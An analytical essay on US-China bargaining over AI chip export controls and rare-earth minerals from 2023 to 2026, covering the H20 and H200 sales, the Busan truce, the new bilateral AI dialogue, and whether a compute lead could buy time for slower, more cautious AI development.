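China responded with its own export controls. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. Most observers saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

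The two governments still talked about AI. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither country was known to be planning to give AI that control. But China made it without getting any relief on chips, and the United States imposed the memory controls about two weeks later.

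### The H20 and rare earths

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American rules on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it there, which stopped sales. That month, during a tariff war, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for car motors, missiles and many other machines. China refines most of the world's supply. Magnets became so scarce that Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May.

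When the two governments met in London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences, and the United States agreed to lift several restrictions it had added in May, including one on chip-design software. In mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington would let it sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this as part of the deal over magnets, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 a negotiating chip.

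The administration's account of the H20 decision as a trade for magnets may be too simple. China's magnet exports to the United States were already about seven times higher in June than in May, before Nvidia could ship any H20s. American negotiators may have promised the chips privately in London, which would explain the early rise. But members of Congress were attacking the administration for lifting the ban, and a reversal is easier to defend if it looks like a trade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied President Trump in person.

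China then turned the chips down. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to ask whether the H20 had a hidden back door, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. If Beijing released the magnets to get the H20, it made very little use of the concession. The design software was probably worth more to Beijing, because China's own chip designers depend on American programs.

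### The truce in Busan

On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. China responded on 9 October with much wider rare-earth controls, using its own chokepoint against the supply chain on which the American chip controls depend. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence for some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing also said it would review case by case any rare earths meant for advanced chips or for AI with military uses.

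Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans, but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. The United States suspended its new blacklist rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. Trump said the two leaders had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation of chips at the time.

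According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the truce also rested on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as critical minerals kept arriving from China. So China, with much less compute, got the United States to stop adding controls for about a year.

The outcome depends on how much each side would lose without a deal, across all the issues between them, so a bargaining model that counted only chips would not predict this result. China's chip shortage was real, but the American magnet shortage was more urgent. A few months without magnets can close American car factories, while going that long without better chips delays some Chinese AI models.

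Both governments suspended their rules without repealing them, so either could quickly renew its threat. A short-term agreement is easier to reach because less depends on its terms, as Fearon argued in his work on bargaining, but it is also worth less. The United States later complained that magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller amounts than expected, and Bessent raised this with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade talks, in early November 2026. If the two sides disagree about shipments that customs officers can weigh, they would have much more trouble with a limit on training runs.

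### The H200 that Beijing did not want

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. He wanted 25% of the revenue for the US government but did not publicly ask Beijing for anything, and China announced no concession in return.

The Commerce Department drafted conditions for the sales and showed them to Nvidia early in 2026. Nvidia then asked Chinese companies for comments, and Alibaba and ByteDance sent back edits. These details come from a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). By the end of May, the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

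The rule of thumb of 3.25 months per doubling gives a rough idea of how much Washington was offering. An H200 performs about as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so 900,000 of them would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If China's total compute was 2.7 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's lower count, all these chips would have raised it by a third and shortened the American lead by about six weeks. If the total was nearer 6 million, they would have raised it by 15% and shortened the lead by about three weeks.

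Most of the chips never reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing held up the imports. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China built up its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But companies were unlikely to have edited the terms of sale if they did not want the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval.

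Beijing still cared about compute despite its refusal, since it let the same companies rent better chips in Malaysia. An H200 sold in China takes a customer away from Huawei, but a chip rented in Johor mostly does not, because a company that rents abroad may still buy from Huawei at home. This arrangement suited Beijing well until Washington restricted the rentals, which helps explain why Chinese officials objected to the November rule much more loudly than they had ever welcomed the H200.

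### The September summit and the AI dialogue

On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out chip export controls. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up an incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, this summit and one in Beijing in May also produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions and extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027.

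China's commerce ministry called the Manhattan session the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Because Bessent and He lead the talks on tariffs and minerals as well as AI, they could fairly easily trade chips for limits on AI if their leaders wanted to.

The United States and China have not publicly tried to negotiate limits on what either may build. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not set such limits. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the scholar Gilad Abiri suggested a more demanding version, in which the two sides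 would discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither proposal needs a deal on chips, which may be why pre-release practice is the most promising subject for the talks.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met again. Several reports predicted a session in the week of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the session took place or was postponed.

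### China's response to the November rule

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent had pushed the rule through. Less than a week earlier, he had presented the AI dialogue as an example of responsible leadership. The timing probably had more to do with politics in Washington than with the talks. Huang had just resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and Congress was accusing the Commerce Department of being too lenient.

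China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries also said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed.

An obvious way for Beijing to retaliate was to let its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November. China extended the suspension instead, though only to 27 January. The two countries' new working group on farm trade also met in Beijing as planned on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

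This is the closest China has come to a concession under pressure over compute. If the truce traded American restraint on technology for Chinese minerals, the United States stopped keeping its side and China kept supplying the minerals anyway. But China may just have been waiting. Another summit was due in Miami in December, and a two-month extension let China save the threat for the talks on renewing the truce. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry again listed the rule among its grievances, so it had not dropped the matter.

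Beijing also has a reason not to wait too long. The United States is making deals with other countries to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals, just as China is trying to replace American chips. Each government's leverage will probably weaken, and neither knows whose will weaken faster.

The two governments could still make a trade in the next few months. The truce ends on 10 January, the suspension of the minerals ban ends on 27 January, and some overseas data centres need permission by 17 February to keep serving Chinese clients, as Lin reports. Because the Commerce Department decides requests for permission one at a time, Washington could offer Beijing approvals without changing the rule.

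The Shenzhen meeting produced one statement about AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI). In China's account, Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. As in Lima two years earlier, the promise required little of either country, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition between them.

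### Leverage, lead or spur

The United States has said it exchanged chips for magnets, but it has never publicly offered chips in return for a limit on AI. People who want to use chips as leverage for safety terms can therefore fairly say that nobody has tried it. China cares about the controls. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that they upset Beijing more than anything except perhaps Taiwan.

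Neither of the two chips Washington has offered was Nvidia's best, so they are poor evidence of what a better offer could achieve. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump talked about selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). By then they will be an old generation, so offering them gives Washington little bargaining power now. Current chips would be worth more to Beijing, but selling them would also shrink the United States' lead more. Beijing would also have to believe that deliveries would continue, which is harder after November.

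The American government's stated position is closer to keeping the lead and never trading it away. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". The record gives this view some support, because when Washington traded away controls, it got mineral supplies that Beijing could cut off again within months, while any chips China bought would have kept running for years.

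But a control that Washington refuses to negotiate over can't win a concession. Its only value is in slowing China down, and estimates of the lead so far suggest that it does so by months. Washington has not held to this position consistently either, since it approved the H20 and the H200 for sale to China within five months of each other.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that controls mainly push China towards self-sufficiency. In his view, Beijing does not want American chips in its AI systems because Washington could exploit the dependence at any time, and it accepts a temporary gap in training chips to gain independence. Investors seemed to agree that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. The day after the November rule came out, shares in SMIC, the Chinese foundry, rose by as much as 9%, while those in Z.ai and MiniMax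 fell by more than 6%.

China's effort to build up its own chipmakers is the best explanation of why it refused the H20 and the H200. It is a weaker argument for relaxing the controls, because the effort continued after Washington relaxed them. It also began long before the 2022 controls, with a national chip fund in 2014. Controls have probably made the effort more urgent, but removing them now would not end it.

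MacCarthy, writing just before the new rule, also expected the AI safety talks to survive the scandal over Huang. The Shenzhen summit went ahead after the rule and both leaders were friendly, so chip controls have not wrecked the relationship. News of the AI dialogue's second session will make it clearer whether the controls have damaged that dialogue.

All three views can be partly right, depending on what Washington is trying to get. The threat of new controls is somewhat useful in trade talks, where China wants stability and the United States wants minerals. It is much less useful for getting limits on AI, because China would have to make a permanent concession in return for chips it is trying to do without.

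### Spending a lead on caution

A compute lead could also be useful without any Chinese concession, if the United States used it to slow down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that denying chips to China would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead.

His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for labs to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate on how fast to advance, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Outside evaluation need not take much time, but coordinated slowing would use up some of the lead. Cooperation with China would become necessary once the lead ran low.

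A simple calculation shows how much slowing a given lead would pay for. Suppose that both countries normally advance at the same speed, the American lead is L months, and American labs slow to a fraction s of their usual speed while Chinese labs carry on. Chinese labs catch up after:

T = L / (1 − s)

With a lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average estimate, American labs could stop for seven months, work at half speed for 14 months, or work at three-quarters speed for 28 months before Chinese labs caught up. With a lead of four months, the low end of Epoch's range, they could work at half speed for only eight months. Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy, and Gan's model of a pause suggests that this effect could be large. But Amodei wrote in September that AI systems were beginning to speed up their own development. If that continues, a lead of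 a few months could become a much larger gap in capability, and the side that slowed down would risk more.

A national lead over China gives an individual American company little room to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete more closely with each other than with any Chinese lab, so a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to American rivals long before DeepSeek caught up. This is the best reason for the second step in Amodei's essay. It also means that chip controls can make a slowdown possible only if American companies agree to one or the government requires it.

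The American government does not seem inclined to give up some of its lead to be more cautious. Bessent says that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. On this view, the lead protects the country, and a smaller lead would protect it less. Trump said after Shenzhen that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". His objection is more about money than about China, so a wider compute gap would not address it.

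The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* treated the September calls for a slower pace as a plan to preserve American dominance, and the policy Amodei argues for does depend on China staying behind. That does not make his argument wrong, but it makes the same controls much harder to present to Beijing as a contribution to everyone's safety.

### Whether Beijing links a pause to chips

There is little public sign that Chinese officials have asked for chips in return for heeding American calls for caution, though that would be a natural reply. They complain about export controls and support talks on AI safety, but mostly keep the two subjects apart. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen followed this pattern, with one passage on addressing each other's economic concerns and another on keeping AI under human control. China's readout did not mention chips, according to CNA.

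China Daily's editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), comes closest to linking the export restrictions to the AI talks. It welcomed the dialogue but said that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. The editorial questioned American sincerity but did not suggest that China would accept a slower pace if the restrictions were lifted. The foreign ministry's statement of 28 September said that the AI dialogue belongs to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which leaves room for a demand to lift the restrictions but does not make one.

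Chinese scholars have made similar remarks. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States needed to deal with the friction its new rule had caused, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. He was talking about US-China relations in general and offered nothing on AI.

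Beijing has not said what it would want in return for a pause, which is consistent with its choices on the H20 and the H200. On 23 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China was in talks to buy the less advanced chips that Trump wanted to sell. The spokesman said only that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. If Chinese negotiators asked for chips in exchange for a pause, they would have to admit how much the shortage hurts, and Washington could then ask for more. They would also be asking their own government to depend again on a supplier that it has spent years trying to replace.
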